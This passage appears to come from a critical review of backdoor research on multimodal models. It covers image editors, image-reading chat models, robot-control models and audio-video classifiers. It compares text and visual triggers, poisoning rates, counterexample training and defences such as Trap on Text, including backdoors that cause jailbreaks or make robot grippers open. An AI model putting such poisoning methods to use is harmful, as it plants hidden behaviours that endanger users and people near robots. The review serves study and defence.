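However, the single-trigger rates come from only one of the four editors, and Guo and colleagues don't report repeated runs. They used a separate image classifier to decide whether each output matched the target and give its accuracy only as over 90%, so differences of a few points mean little. Classifier error can't explain a drop from 96.45% to 0%, but the published method doesn't explain it either.

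The rescaling rule swaps the sizes of the text and image gradients instead of equalising them. It calculates the ratio ρ of the text gradient's size to the image gradient's size, divides the text gradient by ρ and multiplies the image gradient by ρ. If the sizes are 4 and 1, then ρ = 4 and the new sizes are 1 and 4, so the image trigger now has the advantage that the text trigger had before. Using the square root of ρ would have made both sizes 2.

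The swap could also hinder the trigger that still needs training. Suppose the editor has learned the word, so the text gradient has fallen to 0.01, while the image gradient is still 1. The swap raises the text gradient to 1 and cuts the image gradient to 0.01. A method like Peng and colleagues' would identify text as dominant because it contributes more to the prediction, and would reduce its gradient. Guo and colleagues cite that work as inspiration, but the two methods can push training in opposite directions.

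Another problem is that the losses in the published algorithm should produce a backdoor that either trigger can activate alone, yet neither trigger works alone in the reported result. One gradient comes from inputs with only the text trigger and the other from inputs with only the image trigger, and both use the attacker's picture as the desired output. The algorithm includes no counterexamples and no term for clean inputs, although the paper's general description of backdoor training includes a clean-input term.

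Perhaps the editor was trained on examples with both triggers, and the separate losses served only to measure the imbalance. In the illustration, an even split would give each trigger a score of 0.5, so a threshold between 0.5 and 1 would produce a both-trigger backdoor. That could explain the result without counterexamples, but only if the split were even and the threshold in that range for nearly every photograph. Or the training data may have contained counterexamples that the paper doesn't mention. The training code would show which losses and examples produced the result. Until that is clear, the experiment can't separate the effect of rebalancing from the effect of the data.

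The paper has other inconsistencies. According to its abstract, the visual modality is often stronger, but in the body, the theorem and the comparison above, text is stronger. For the style attack, TrojanEdit's scores for preserving ordinary edits on the four editors (95, 98, 96 and 95) are identical to its attack success rates. The same is true of BAGM, a text-trigger attack included for comparison. This looks like a copying error, and it leaves the claim about edit quality in the style attack without usable evidence.

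### The proof that one trigger suppresses the other

Guo and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why the text trigger wins. It assumes that the average size of the text gradient is always at least γ times that of the image gradient, where γ is greater than 1. It then claims that, as training continues, the total change to the weights from the image trigger becomes negligible compared with the total change from the text trigger:

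size of total image update / size of total text update → 0

The proof is meant to show that this ratio is at most 1/γ, and therefore tends to zero because γ is greater than 1. The second step doesn't follow from the first. Suppose the text gradient has size 2 at every step, the image gradient has size 1, and neither changes direction. The assumption holds with γ = 2, but the ratio stays at 1/2 however long training lasts.

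Even the bound of 1/γ needs an extra assumption. The proof treats the total text update as at least as large as the sum of the sizes of the individual updates. This is true only if they all point in the same direction, since updates in different directions partly cancel. The theorem also refers to a fourth condition, C4, but the paper lists only three.

More seriously, the theorem doesn't describe the process it is supposed to explain. The proof requires the average text gradient to stay above a fixed positive value throughout training, but in the leading explanation, the text gradient shrinks once the model has learned the trigger word, and the image trigger fails because the shared error has shrunk too. The proof also concludes from small weight changes that the image trigger never works, although a small change in the right weights might be enough to activate a backdoor.

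The separate losses add to this mismatch, because the theorem assumes that every poisoned example carries both triggers but defines each gradient on inputs that carry only one. In the one-layer illustration, joint-only training ends with no error when both triggers are present, but the patch alone scores 0.1, an error of 0.9. A loss measured on the patch alone would therefore still produce a large gradient where the joint loss produces none.

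The gradient explanation could still be right even though the proof fails. The shared-error argument doesn't depend on this theorem and remains a reasonable account of joint-only poisoning. To test it, researchers could record both gradients while an editor trains on joint-only data, then repeat the run with only the text gradient reduced. If the explanation is right, the image trigger should gain influence in the second run. For mixed poisoning, they would also have to show why the editor doesn't learn the image trigger from its errors on image-only examples.

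### Searching for TrojanEdit's triggers

Guo and colleagues tested whether TIJO, which searches for the text and image triggers together and had worked well on question-answering models, could identify their backdoored editors. The AUC was 0.14 to 0.33 for the text search, 0.11 to 0.24 for the image search and 0.19 to 0.41 for the joint search. They conclude that TIJO is ineffective against their attack.

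An AUC of 0.11 means that the clean model looked more suspicious than the backdoored one in 89% of comparisons, whereas guessing would give about 50%. Reversing the ranking would raise the AUC to 0.89, but a defender would have to know in advance to reverse it, which would take tests on other editors known to be clean or backdoored. Guo and colleagues also don't state how many models they compared, so the numbers could be unstable.

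Guo and colleagues also don't explain how they adapted TIJO's search to an image editor, which has neither the list of possible answers nor the object detector that TIJO relies on.

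## Chat models that read images

A chat model such as LLaVA converts a photograph into several hundred image tokens, which its language model reads alongside the user's message. *BackdoorVLM*, the broadest comparison of triggers in such models, covers twelve attacks on two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, each with about 7 billion parameters.

### How the benchmark works

Each training set combined poisoned examples with 20,000 clean ones, which were captions, short questions and longer conversations about photographs. The main tests used 200 poisoned examples, a poisoning rate of about 1%, and adding 1,000 gave a rate of about 5%. Three of the attacks put a trigger in the text, five put one in the image, and four put triggers in both.

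The attacks aimed at five behaviours:

- Refusal: the model replies with a fixed sentence declining to help.
- Added sentence: the model answers normally, then adds a fixed sentence.
- Jailbreak: the model complies with a harmful request.
- Concept substitution: the model calls a car a banana.
- Perceptual hijack: the model describes the Mona Lisa instead of the user's picture.

The first three change how the model responds, while the last two change what it reports seeing.

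In the main tests, training updated the language model and the connector but left the image encoder frozen, as developers commonly do when they adapt these models. Ordinary performance fell only slightly. On questions about photographs, LLaVA's score fell from 76.7 to about 75.2 and Qwen's from 83.1 to about 81.7. These results barely differed between triggers.

### Words, patches and whole-image patterns

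The comparison is clearest for refusal because, at the 1% rate, neither model ever produced the fixed sentence without a trigger. The table shows the attack success rate (%) for six of the attacks.

| Trigger | LLaVA, 1% poisoned | Qwen, 1% poisoned | LLaVA, 5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word in the message | 100.0 | 99.9 | not reported |
| Small patch of noise | 0.0 | 5.2 | 99.0 |
| Faint stripes over the whole photograph | 0.0 | 14.0 | 98.8 |
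| Cartoon blended over the whole photograph | 97.3 | 64.3 | 99.4 |
| Photograph replaced by a fixed picture | 99.9 | 94.9 | not reported |
| Rare word and small patch | 100.0 | 100.0 | not reported |

The last row doesn't show whether the patch contributes anything, because the word alone already works on almost every input.

The Hello Kitty picture, blended in at 20% strength, was almost as effective as the trigger word in LLaVA but much less so in Qwen. The gap between the two models was wider for the added sentence, which was 93.5% effective in LLaVA and 29.9% in Qwen. *Under the Skin* (2026) reports a similar pattern across several newer LLaVA, InternVL and Qwen models, with text triggers at or near 100% in most tests and image triggers ranging from 0% to 100%.

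*BackdoorVLM* attributes the cartoon's success to the large area it covers. Area can't be the whole explanation, because the stripes also cover the entire photograph and had no effect in LLaVA at the same poisoning rate. Perhaps the cartoon did better because it shows a cat, and the frozen encoder had learned to recognise pictures of things. Blending in an abstract pattern at the same strength would test this.

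In LLaVA, increasing the number of poisoned examples from 200 to 1,000 raised the success rate of both the patch and the stripes from 0% to about 99%. The word trigger needed no more than 200 examples, so the main difference between it and the patch may be how many examples the model needs to learn each one.

*Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports results that suggest a similar threshold. The researchers planted a small black square as the trigger in 10% of the training images, filtered out most of the poisoned examples and trained the model again. Their figures imply that the filter missed about 197 of 1,000 poisoned examples in a captioning task. The retrained LLaVA gave the attacker's output on 1.4% of triggered images, compared with 82.8% without the filter. In a task on diagrams, the filter missed about 136 examples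 and the rate was 0%. InternVL, another chat model, still had a rate of 12.4% after training on about 180 missed captioning examples, so the threshold differs between models. The poisoned examples that escape a filter may also be less effective than average.

A model can learn an image trigger even when the trigger is small. In *TrojVLM*, Lyu, Pang and colleagues (2024) poisoned 10% of the captioning data for BLIP-2, an earlier model that reads images and writes text. The attack succeeded on 97.9% of images with a patch of 20 × 20 pixels, less than 0.8% of the picture, and on 66.4% with a patch of 5 × 5 pixels. The attacker controlled the training and used a modified loss.

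### Removing one trigger

*BackdoorVLM* also tests each two-trigger attack with the text trigger alone and with the image trigger alone. The next table gives the results for the word and the noise patch in LLaVA, after joint-only poisoning at 1%.

| Target behaviour | Word alone (%) | Patch alone (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Added sentence | 99.3 | 0.0 | 99.2 |
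| Jailbreak | 99.9 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| Concept substitution | 74.2 | 0.0 | 77.5 |
| Perceptual hijack | 98.7 | 0.0 | 98.7 |

The backdoor follows the text-only rule almost exactly, as do the benchmark's other two-trigger attacks, which involve refusal, the added sentence and jailbreaks. In both models, the text trigger alone succeeded at least 98% of the time, and the image trigger alone succeeded at most 4% of the time.

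Image triggers contributed more when the attack aimed to make the model call a car a banana. The text and image triggers contributed most evenly in an adaptation of Walmer and colleagues' attack, which used a patch designed so that CLIP would encode it like a photograph of a banana. In Qwen, the success rate was 4.8% with no trigger, 14.5% with the text trigger, 11.2% with the patch and 26.5% with both. The TMA was therefore 12.5 percentage points for the text and 9.2 for the image, and the CTI was 5.6.

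A patch that resembles a banana might make even an unpoisoned model mention bananas. The benchmark reports no test of the patch on a clean model, so some of the effect attributed to the image trigger may not come from the backdoor. The attack also failed on almost three-quarters of the inputs that contained both triggers.

### Whether the image triggers were too faint

*BackdoorVLM* attributes text dominance to these models' natural tendency to prioritise language. The noise patch is a poor test of that claim, because 200 examples were too few for LLaVA to learn it even without a competing trigger word. A trigger the model hasn't learned would have less effect than any trigger it has learned, whatever the modality.

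Longer training separates the two explanations better. LLaVA was trained for two epochs (passes through the data) in the main tests and for five in a further test. When the patch was the only trigger, its success rate rose quickly in the first few epochs for behaviours such as refusal, even at a poisoning rate of 1%, but it remained unreliable for the two behaviours that change what the model reports seeing. When the word was also a trigger, the patch alone had a success rate near 0% for all five epochs, while the word alone worked about as well as both triggers together from the first epoch.

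So for at least some behaviours, LLaVA could learn the patch from a small set of examples, but did not when the same examples also contained the word. The shared-error explanation predicts this for joint-only poisoning.

For a stronger test, *BackdoorVLM* added both kinds of counterexample for each example with both triggers, using the same photograph and message. The next table gives the results for refusal. In every row, the image trigger alone succeeded on at most 0.1% of inputs.

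| Model and image trigger | Joint-only: text alone (%) | Joint-only: both (%) | Counterexamples: text alone (%) | Counterexamples: both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, noise patch | 100.0 | 100.0 | 79.1 | 81.7 |
| LLaVA, optimized patch | 100.0 | 100.0 | 9.3 | 98.8 |
| LLaVA, partial blend | 100.0 | 100.0 | 80.0 | 92.8 |
| Qwen, noise patch | 99.8 | 100.0 | 9.8 | 93.6 |
| Qwen, optimized patch | 100.0 | 100.0 | 5.8 | 98.4 |
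| Qwen, partial blend | 100.0 | 99.8 | 7.3 | 100.0 |

The optimized patch made no difference in LLaVA after joint-only poisoning, but it raised the success rate by almost 90 points after poisoning with counterexamples, so the model could clearly detect it. With joint-only poisoning, LLaVA had not learned to use the patch because the text trigger was enough to fit the training data, as in the older question-answering models.

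The result for Qwen's noise patch is more surprising. As the only trigger, the patch succeeded on 5.2% of inputs at the same poisoning rate, yet here it added 84 points to the effect of the word. One possible reason is that the counterexamples paired the same photograph and message with different answers depending on whether the patch was present, which isolates the patch as the cause. The trigger word may also have helped by marking the few messages in which the patch mattered. Attention maps published by Walmer and colleagues fit this idea. In models with an optimized patch, attention went to the patch when the question contained the trigger word and stayed on the relevant objects when it didn't. However, the maps show only a few examples from much older models.

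LLaVA, in contrast, barely used the noise patch even when trained with counterexamples. Across the five behaviours, the word alone triggered the attacker's answer on 19.7% to 79.1% of inputs, and adding the patch never raised the rate by more than 4.3 percentage points. If LLaVA couldn't detect the patch, it had no way to tell the training examples that paired the trigger word with the attacker's answer from the equal number that paired it with the ordinary one. That would explain why the word triggered the attacker's answer only part of the time.

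Faintness therefore explains the noise patch's results in LLaVA's main tests, but not the optimized patch's. The model may rely on whichever trigger it can learn from fewer examples, which in these tests was usually the word, so these results don't show that text triggers are stronger because they are text.

A fairer test would pair the trigger word with the blended cartoon, which alone succeeded on 97.3% of inputs in LLaVA, but the benchmark doesn't include this pair. The closest pair it includes uses a partial blend, which adds a pattern only to important parts of the photograph. The text trigger still dominated after joint-only poisoning with that pair, but the benchmark doesn't include results for the partial blend alone. Another useful test would be to make the text trigger harder to learn and see whether the image trigger then dominates.

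### Training different parts of the model

Freezing the image encoder could also favour text triggers, since a patch has to pass through weights that can't adapt to it. *BackdoorVLM* tested which parts of LLaVA can learn an image trigger by training them separately. The noise patch was the only trigger, and 5% of the data was poisoned.

| Parts trained | Refusal (%) | Added sentence (%) | Jailbreak (%) | Concept substitution (%) | Perceptual hijack (%) |
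|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | 99.8 | 86.8 | 97.1 | 41.4 | 85.6 |
| Language model | 99.6 | 91.6 | 97.1 | 64.0 | 45.7 |
| Language model and connector | 99.3 | 95.5 | 97.1 | 64.8 | 59.5 |
| All three | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 77.1 | 98.4 |

For refusal, the choice of which part to train makes little difference. The frozen encoder must be passing on enough information about the patch for the language model to recognise it, so it restricts visual information much less than the object detector did in the older question-answering models.

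The encoder matters more when the model has to describe the Mona Lisa. Training the encoder alone gave a success rate of 85.6%, compared with 59.5% for training the language model and connector together. This contradicts the benchmark's claim that success increases for every target as training extends to the language model and connector.

These differences also depend on the training method. When the language model and connector were trained with LoRA, the perceptual hijack succeeded on 93.6% of inputs instead of 59.5%, even though the encoder was still frozen. The two methods may have needed different settings, so it's hard to know how much of any gap comes from which parts were trained. The comparison also includes no text trigger, so it doesn't show whether training the encoder would make a two-trigger backdoor depend more on the image.

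### Image triggers that override the question

An image trigger can control the answer just as completely without a text trigger. In *Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) planted image triggers in LLaVA and InternVL at a poisoning rate of 10%. The attacker's intended output was a sentence declining to answer. They found that when the photograph contained the trigger, changing the question had unusually little effect on the answer.

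They also measured attention, the weights that set how much each token influences the next step of the computation. In LLaVA, image tokens received a larger share of attention relative to text tokens when the patch was present. Rong and colleagues (2025) had found that attention within the photograph also concentrated on the patch. The effect was consistent enough for their filter to find 94.7% of the poisoned examples in a set of science questions, and 98.8% of the examples it flagged were poisoned.

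*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) reports that attention concentrates on trigger words in the same way in text-only models. The concentration therefore seems to reveal which trigger a model has learned, rather than a general bias toward one modality.

High attention to a patch doesn't prove that the patch causes the answer. Lyu and colleagues tested for causation more directly in BLIP-2 by zeroing all image tokens except the 1% that contained the trigger. The model still produced the attacker's sentence at a high rate, so the patch was enough on its own. In their example with every image token zeroed, the model gave an ordinary description.

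Rong and colleagues turned the reduced sensitivity to text into a detector called Trap on Text, which works as follows:

1. Record the model's answer to the photograph and the original question.
2. Replace every token of the question with a random one, keep the photograph, and record the new answer.
3. Treat the input as suspicious if the two answers share a phrase of at least a set length.
4. Compare the model's uncertainty in the two answers, and classify a suspicious input as triggered if the difference is below a threshold.

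The measure of uncertainty is entropy. If the model gives each possible next token i a probability pᵢ, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

The entropy H is zero when the model is certain of the next token and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. The detector averages H over all the tokens in an answer. Random text usually makes a model less certain, so a clean input should show a larger change in entropy than one with a working image trigger.

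The main tests covered both models, two sets of questions and two kinds of image trigger. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on 91% to 100% of triggered inputs. With Trap on Text, the success rate was at most 0.3%, and accuracy on clean inputs barely changed. None of the three competing defences, which try to clean the input before the model answers, brought the success rate below 69%.

The test questions made detection easier than it would often be in practice. In their 2025 study, Rong and colleagues used two multiple-choice question sets and had the model answer with the letter of an option, while the attacker's output was a whole sentence. Two one-letter clean answers can't share a long phrase, so flagging every full sentence might have worked almost as well. Detection would be harder with captions, because a model might describe a photograph in similar words even if the instruction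 is nonsense.

The results for lower poisoning rates are also hard to interpret. At 1%, the patch still succeeded on 4.77% of inputs with the detector in place, but Rong and colleagues don't give the rate without it. Their 2025 study used 6,218 science questions for training. If they used the same set here, only 62 examples were poisoned, possibly too few to plant a strong backdoor.

Trap on Text's performance against a two-trigger backdoor should depend on which triggers activate the backdoor. Replacing the question leaves an image trigger in place, so a backdoor that needs only the image trigger, or either trigger, would still activate and be detected. If the backdoor needs the text trigger, alone or together with the image trigger, replacing the question removes it, and the answer changes as it would for a clean input. Trap on Text should therefore miss the word-and-patch backdoors in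 *BackdoorVLM*, where the word accounts for nearly all of the attack's effect.

Rong and colleagues tested a backdoor with triggers in both modalities, adding the word "banana" to the question and altering the image. The detector reduced the success rate from 32.02% to 4.46% with the patch (a drop of 86%) and from 21.76% to 0.69% with the blended image (97%), even though its random text had removed the word. This suggests that the image trigger was usually sufficient, whereas the text trigger dominated in *BackdoorVLM*. Rong and colleagues used an ordinary word and a poisoning rate of 10%, which may have favored the image trigger more than the rare word and 1% rate in *BackdoorVLM*.

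But the evidence is indirect. Rong and colleagues don't report single-trigger success rates for this backdoor or explain why it worked on less than a third of inputs. The nonsense question alone could also have prompted the refusal, since "I can't answer this question" is a reasonable reply to random words. Asking the same nonsense questions about photographs without the trigger would show how often that happens.

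## Robot-control models and the dispute over vision

In chat models that read images, the text trigger usually dominates. Researchers disagree about whether this also holds for vision-language-action models, which control robots. Some have found that text triggers work better than visual ones, while others call these models "vision-dominant" and expect text triggers to fail.

A vision-language-action model reads camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and produces movements for a robot arm. Some also read the robot's state. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) divides these models into an image encoder, a language model that combines the image with the instruction, and a decoder that turns the result into movements. In OpenVLA, the decoder generates movements as tokens, much as a chat model generates words. In π0, it uses flow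 matching, which starts with random noise and gradually turns it into a smooth movement.

These models learn by imitating demonstrations, which are recordings of a robot carrying out a task. An attacker poisons a demonstration by adding a trigger and replacing some or all of the movements. Most of the experiments use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tasks each. The Object suite varies the objects, Spatial varies their positions, and Goal varies what the robot has to do. The fourth suite, LIBERO-10, contains longer tasks.

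### What counts as a successful attack

The loosest measure counts any failed task as a success for the attacker. Visual triggers score well on this measure. *BadVLA* (2025) reports attack success rates above 93% in every suite against OpenVLA with a red mug as the trigger. But robots also fail without a trigger. In one set of experiments, SpatialVLA, another model that generates movements as tokens, completed 14% to 23% of LIBERO-10 tasks on clean inputs. This measure would therefore have given an attack success rate of at least 77% with no trigger.

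Stricter measures require a particular movement. *DropVLA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) counts an attack as successful only if the gripper opens within 0.05 seconds of the trigger's appearance. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) requires the robot to reproduce a whole sequence of movements chosen by the attacker. A robot is unlikely to do this by accident, but it may recognise the trigger and still fail because it performs the attacker's task badly.

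### Text ahead of vision in AttackVLA

Li and colleagues compared three kinds of backdoor in OpenVLA, SpatialVLA and π0-fast, a version of π0 that generates tokens. The visual trigger was a popcorn container in the scene, the text trigger was the word "magic" between asterisks, and the third backdoor used both. They poisoned 4% of the demonstrations. The table gives the average success rate over the four LIBERO suites.

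| Model | Visual trigger (%) | Text trigger (%) | Both triggers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 50.35 | 86.35 | 75.35 |
| SpatialVLA | 46.78 | 58.68 | 51.63 |
| π0-fast | 41.50 | 55.00 | 48.23 |
| Average | 46.21 | 66.68 | 58.40 |

The text trigger did better than the visual trigger in all 12 combinations of model and suite. If neither had an advantage and the combinations were independent, this would happen about once in 4,096 times. The lead ranged from one percentage point for OpenVLA on the Object suite to 95 points for OpenVLA on the Goal suite, where text succeeded on 100% of trials and vision on 5.3%. Without that Goal suite result, the average lead falls from 20 points to 14.

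The Goal suite keeps the objects and their layout the same, so only the instruction determines which of the ten tasks the robot should perform. A visual trigger there has to override that instruction, which might explain OpenVLA's result. SpatialVLA's results don't fit this explanation well, because its visual trigger succeeded on 47.7% of Goal trials, close to the text trigger's 54.4%.

Li and colleagues also tested an earlier version of DropVLA's attack, which forces the gripper open. The averages were 88.25% for a red dot, 94.92% for the word "carefully" and 93.5% for both. Nearly all of the difference between the dot and the word came from SpatialVLA, where the word scored 95% and the dot 73.75%. On OpenVLA, the dot scored slightly higher than the word, at 97% compared with 94.5%.

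### Why a second trigger can lower success

Adding the popcorn container to the text trigger lowered the average success rate by eight points. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to an interaction between the modalities during training but don't examine how the interaction would work.

Clean-input performance also differs between the three kinds of backdoor, so the figures come from separately trained models. The drop therefore doesn't mean that showing the container to a model with a working text trigger weakens the backdoor. If a model trained on both triggers learned to respond only to the text, it should do about as well as one trained on the text trigger alone, so a real drop would mean that the container changed what the model learned.

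Some models may have come to need both triggers, in which case the less reliable trigger limits the whole backdoor. For example, if the robot arm hides the container in a fifth of the trials, a backdoor that needs both triggers can't succeed in more than 80% of them, however well the model recognises the word. On the Spatial suite, OpenVLA's success rates were 79.3% for the visual trigger, 98.4% for text and 90.0% for both. The last figure is between what would be expected if the model needed both triggers and if it needed only the text. Testing the model with each trigger alone would show which triggers it needs, but Li and colleagues don't report those tests.

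Chance is a simpler explanation. Using both triggers did better than text alone in four of the 12 combinations and equally well in one. Li and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate for the two-trigger backdoor, and the results varied erratically. For SpatialVLA on the Spatial suite, the success rate was 68.3% with 2% of the data poisoned, 53.3% with 4% and 65.6% with 10%. For π0-fast on the Object suite, they report both 56.7% and 43.3% for what seems to be the same setting. With this much variation, an average drop of eight points is weak evidence of interference.

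Training length may matter too. Li and colleagues found that the success rate rose and then fell as training continued, and they chose one length for each model. That length may have suited some triggers better than others.

### The claim that these models are vision-dominant

An, Luo and colleagues (*FlowHijack*, 2026) planted backdoors in π0 using only visual triggers: a white square, an everyday object in an unusual state such as an inverted cup, and a background detail such as a potted plant. They report that text triggers were less viable in preliminary studies because the models often rely mainly on vision.

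In those studies, An and colleagues tested two changes to the instructions for a clean π0. They added "with cup" to an instruction to open a drawer, and the robot still opened the drawer. They then deleted "bowl" from "put the bowl on the plate", and the robot still put the bowl on the plate. They concluded that the model would probably ignore a text trigger. They report no attempt to train one, so the low success rate of text triggers is only a prediction.

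The two tests are also weak evidence that π0 makes little use of text. Opening the drawer is a sensible response to the first instruction. In the second, the remaining words may have been enough to identify one of the ten tasks the model had learned. An and colleagues' baseline suggests that text matters a great deal. The clean π0 completed 95.8% of tasks in the Goal suite, while a model that ignored the instruction would have to guess among the scene's ten tasks and would succeed about 10% of the time.

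An and colleagues cite a separate robustness analysis that supports their view, and these models may well tolerate small changes in wording. They also argue that an attacker can't easily insert words into a user's instruction. This difficulty is a good practical reason to choose a visual trigger, but it doesn't affect how well the model would learn a text trigger.

### Reliance on a modality and learning a trigger in it

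How strongly a model relies on a modality for ordinary inputs is a separate question from how easily it learns a trigger in that modality. A tester can measure reliance by changing the ordinary content, for instance by giving a different instruction for the same scene, and checking whether the robot's movements change. To measure how easily the model learns a trigger, a researcher has to poison the training data and count how many poisoned examples the model needs.

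A simple model shows why the first measurement can't replace the second:

score for the attacker's movement = response to the ordinary input + w × trigger signal

Before poisoning, w is close to zero for almost any trigger, visual or textual. Adding "with cup" to a clean model's instruction tests only this starting value, but the backdoor depends on how quickly w grows during training. That speed depends on how clearly and consistently the trigger reaches the part of the model being trained.

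An and colleagues' results with the inverted cup illustrate the difference. When they adapted BadVLA's training method to π0, the cup caused failure on only 11.2% of Goal trials. They suggest that the model had learned to disregard small visual differences, such as a cup's orientation. With their own training method, the inverted cup caused failure on 100% of Goal trials, while the failure rate with an upright cup was near 10%. If their explanation is right, π0 learned to act on a visual detail it had ignored before, and it might do the same with a word.

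Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TrapVLA*, provide direct evidence that a similar model can learn text triggers. They used π0.5, a later flow-matching model in the same series as π0. Their triggers were ordinary opening phrases, such as "From the robot's perspective," and each of four phrases had to cause a different mistake:

- The gripper closes before it reaches the object.
- The gripper closes at a chosen distance from the object.
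- The gripper opens before the object reaches its destination.
- The gripper releases the object at a chosen distance from its destination.

A trial counted as a success only if the gripper opened or closed near a position set in advance, which excluded most ordinary failures. With standard backdoor training, the phrases caused the intended mistake in 80% to 100% of trials, depending on the suite and the mistake, and in 94% on average. The model could therefore tell four harmless-looking phrases apart. Liu and colleagues trained no visual trigger in π0.5, so they can't say whether the model learns text or visual triggers more easily. Their result is still strong evidence against the prediction that a model of this kind would ignore a text trigger.

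### When vision does better

Xu and colleagues found the opposite of the AttackVLA result. They trained OpenVLA on the Spatial suite to open its gripper when a red circle appeared in the corner of the image. The circle triggered this behavior in 98.67% to 99.83% of trials with only 0.31% of the demonstrations poisoned, which is one or two out of 432. At such low poisoning rates, text triggers were unreliable, and adding text to the circle brought no consistent improvement. When they tested the backdoor on other task suites, they report success rates of 96.27% and 99.09% for attacks that included the visual trigger, compared with 0.72% for text alone.

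DropVLA and AttackVLA report conflicting results, even though all six members of the DropVLA team also worked on AttackVLA. One likely reason is that AttackVLA poisoned its data at 13 times the rate. OpenVLA may need more examples to learn the word than the circle. The two studies also score the attack differently. AttackVLA counts trials in which the arm stays static, without DropVLA's limit of 0.05 seconds.

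Timing may have put DropVLA's text trigger at a disadvantage. In the published method for combining the triggers, the circle appears when the gripper should open, but the word is in the instruction for the whole demonstration, including while the gripper is correctly closed. If Xu and colleagues trained the text-only backdoor in the same way, only the circle indicated when to open the gripper. A visual trigger that stayed in view from the start would make a fairer comparison.

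Liu and colleagues describe the same difficulty. In one of their examples, the phrase is present throughout the demonstration but the attacker changes only 23 movements, so most of the poisoned data teaches the model to behave normally. They compared a visual and a text trigger in OpenVLA-OFT, a modified OpenVLA that predicts movements directly instead of generating tokens. The next table shows their results averaged over the four suites.

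| Mistake | Visual trigger (%) | Text trigger (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper closes early | 20.1 | 6.0 |
| Grasp in the wrong place | 91.5 | 82.0 |
| Gripper opens early | 20.2 | 0.6 |
| Release in the wrong place | 79.0 | 84.2 |
| Average | 52.7 | 43.2 |

The visual trigger scored about ten points higher overall, but both triggers were good at causing errors of position and bad at causing errors of timing. The attacker's goal therefore mattered more than the modality. When Liu and colleagues added a loss term comparing the robot's movements with and without the trigger, the text trigger's average rose from 43% to 96%. OpenVLA-OFT could recognise the phrases, but standard training hadn't taught it to act on them at the right moment.

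Whether text or visual triggers work better varies with the model, the amount of poisoned data and the movement the attacker wants. AttackVLA offers the best evidence for an advantage of text, because it covers three models and the difference consistently favors text. But neither AttackVLA nor TrapVLA shows which trigger would dominate in a model that learned both. Li and colleagues trained a two-trigger backdoor but didn't report results for each trigger alone, and Liu and colleagues trained the two kinds of trigger separately.

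### A backdoor that needs the robot's state and an image

Syeda and Elmahallawy planted their state-and-image backdoor in SmolVLA, a flow-matching model with 450 million parameters. The state trigger was a false reading of the arm's joint positions, and the image trigger was a pattern of noise over the camera image.

To make the backdoor activate only when both triggers were present, they used counterexamples, as Walmer and colleagues had done for question answering. Each counterexample paired a frame containing only one trigger with the movement from the original demonstration.

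| Triggers present | Cube sorting: attack success (%) |
|---|---|
| State trigger alone | 0 |
| Image trigger alone, at half strength | 0 |
| Image trigger alone, at full strength | not reported |
| Both triggers at full strength | 79 |

The missing row matters because the counterexamples for the image also used the half-strength pattern, so no training example showed that the full pattern was insufficient by itself. A model that ignored the state and fired on any full-strength pattern would fit all the examples and produce the same three numbers.

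A variant of the experiment gives some idea of the missing value. Syeda and Elmahallawy replaced the two-part image pattern with a single pattern and tested it alone at full strength. It set off the backdoor on 12% of the test frames, compared with 81% when the state trigger was also present, so the backdoor in this variant depended mostly on having both triggers.

Using fewer counterexamples strengthened the attack. As the share of poisoned frames with both triggers rose from 40% to 75%, the success rate with both triggers present rose from 70% to 86%, and the reported single-trigger rates stayed at 0%. Huang and colleagues had found that too few counterexamples let one trigger alone activate the backdoor in a text model, but their tests used the complete trigger.

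On the pick-and-place task, the counterexamples failed. One trigger alone worked about as often as both together, and the paper doesn't identify which trigger was responsible. The success rate with both triggers also varied erratically with the poisoning rate. It was 41% at a poisoning rate of 10%, 15% at 15%, 43% at 20% and 25%, and 80% at 30%. Repeating the training several times at one rate would show how much of this variation was chance.

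A third version of the attack added a trigger word to the instruction. With all three triggers present, it succeeded on 71% of frames in cube sorting and 63% in pick-and-place. An appendix lists a 0% success rate for each of the six incomplete combinations on both tasks. Those results are not decisive, because the image-only test again used half the pattern. In addition, according to the description of the training data, the incomplete examples left out the trigger word, even though three of the six types supposedly included it. It is therefore unclear whether the model was ever trained on an incomplete set that contained the word.

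A robot can also behave abnormally when the attack's success rate is 0%. Syeda and Elmahallawy built another backdoor that needed both the state trigger and a trigger word. With the state trigger alone, the model never produced the attacker's movement in cube sorting, but only 24% of its predicted movements stayed close to those for a clean input. The false joint reading probably disturbed the robot without activating the backdoor.

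They also adapted the state-and-image backdoor to OpenVLA, which has no separate input for the robot's state. They wrote the false joint reading into the instruction instead, so the attack used a text trigger and an image trigger. It succeeded on 32% to 55% of frames, depending on the LIBERO suite. For these models, the paper reports only the success rate with both triggers, not the single-trigger rates that would have shown whether text or vision dominated.

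## Video models with sound

An attacker can plant one trigger in a video's picture and another in its soundtrack, with no text involved. Hammoud, Liu and colleagues (2023) believed their paper, *Look, Listen, and Attack*, was the first to study such backdoors in action recognition, the task of naming what someone in a clip is doing.

Hammoud and colleagues used Kinetics-Sounds, a collection of clips showing actions that can be recognised by ear. One network processed 32 frames of each clip, and another processed a spectrogram, which shows how strong each pitch is over time. They trained the two networks separately, with 10% of the clips poisoned. The sound trigger was either a faint 800 Hz tone or faint noise between 5 and 6 kHz. The eight visual triggers included a small patch and ordinary video faults such as motion blur.

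Every trigger worked well in its own network. The picture triggers succeeded on at least 97.5% of clips and the sound triggers on about 96%. The networks differed much more on the ordinary task, where clean versions recognised 81.4% of actions from the picture and 49.2% from the sound.

### Early and late fusion

Hammoud and colleagues then combined the networks in two ways. In late fusion, each network gives every action a score, and the system combines the two sets of scores. In early fusion, the system joins the features the networks compute before scoring, and a new classifier learns to identify the action from the joined features. The table gives the attack success rate (%) for every combination of triggers.

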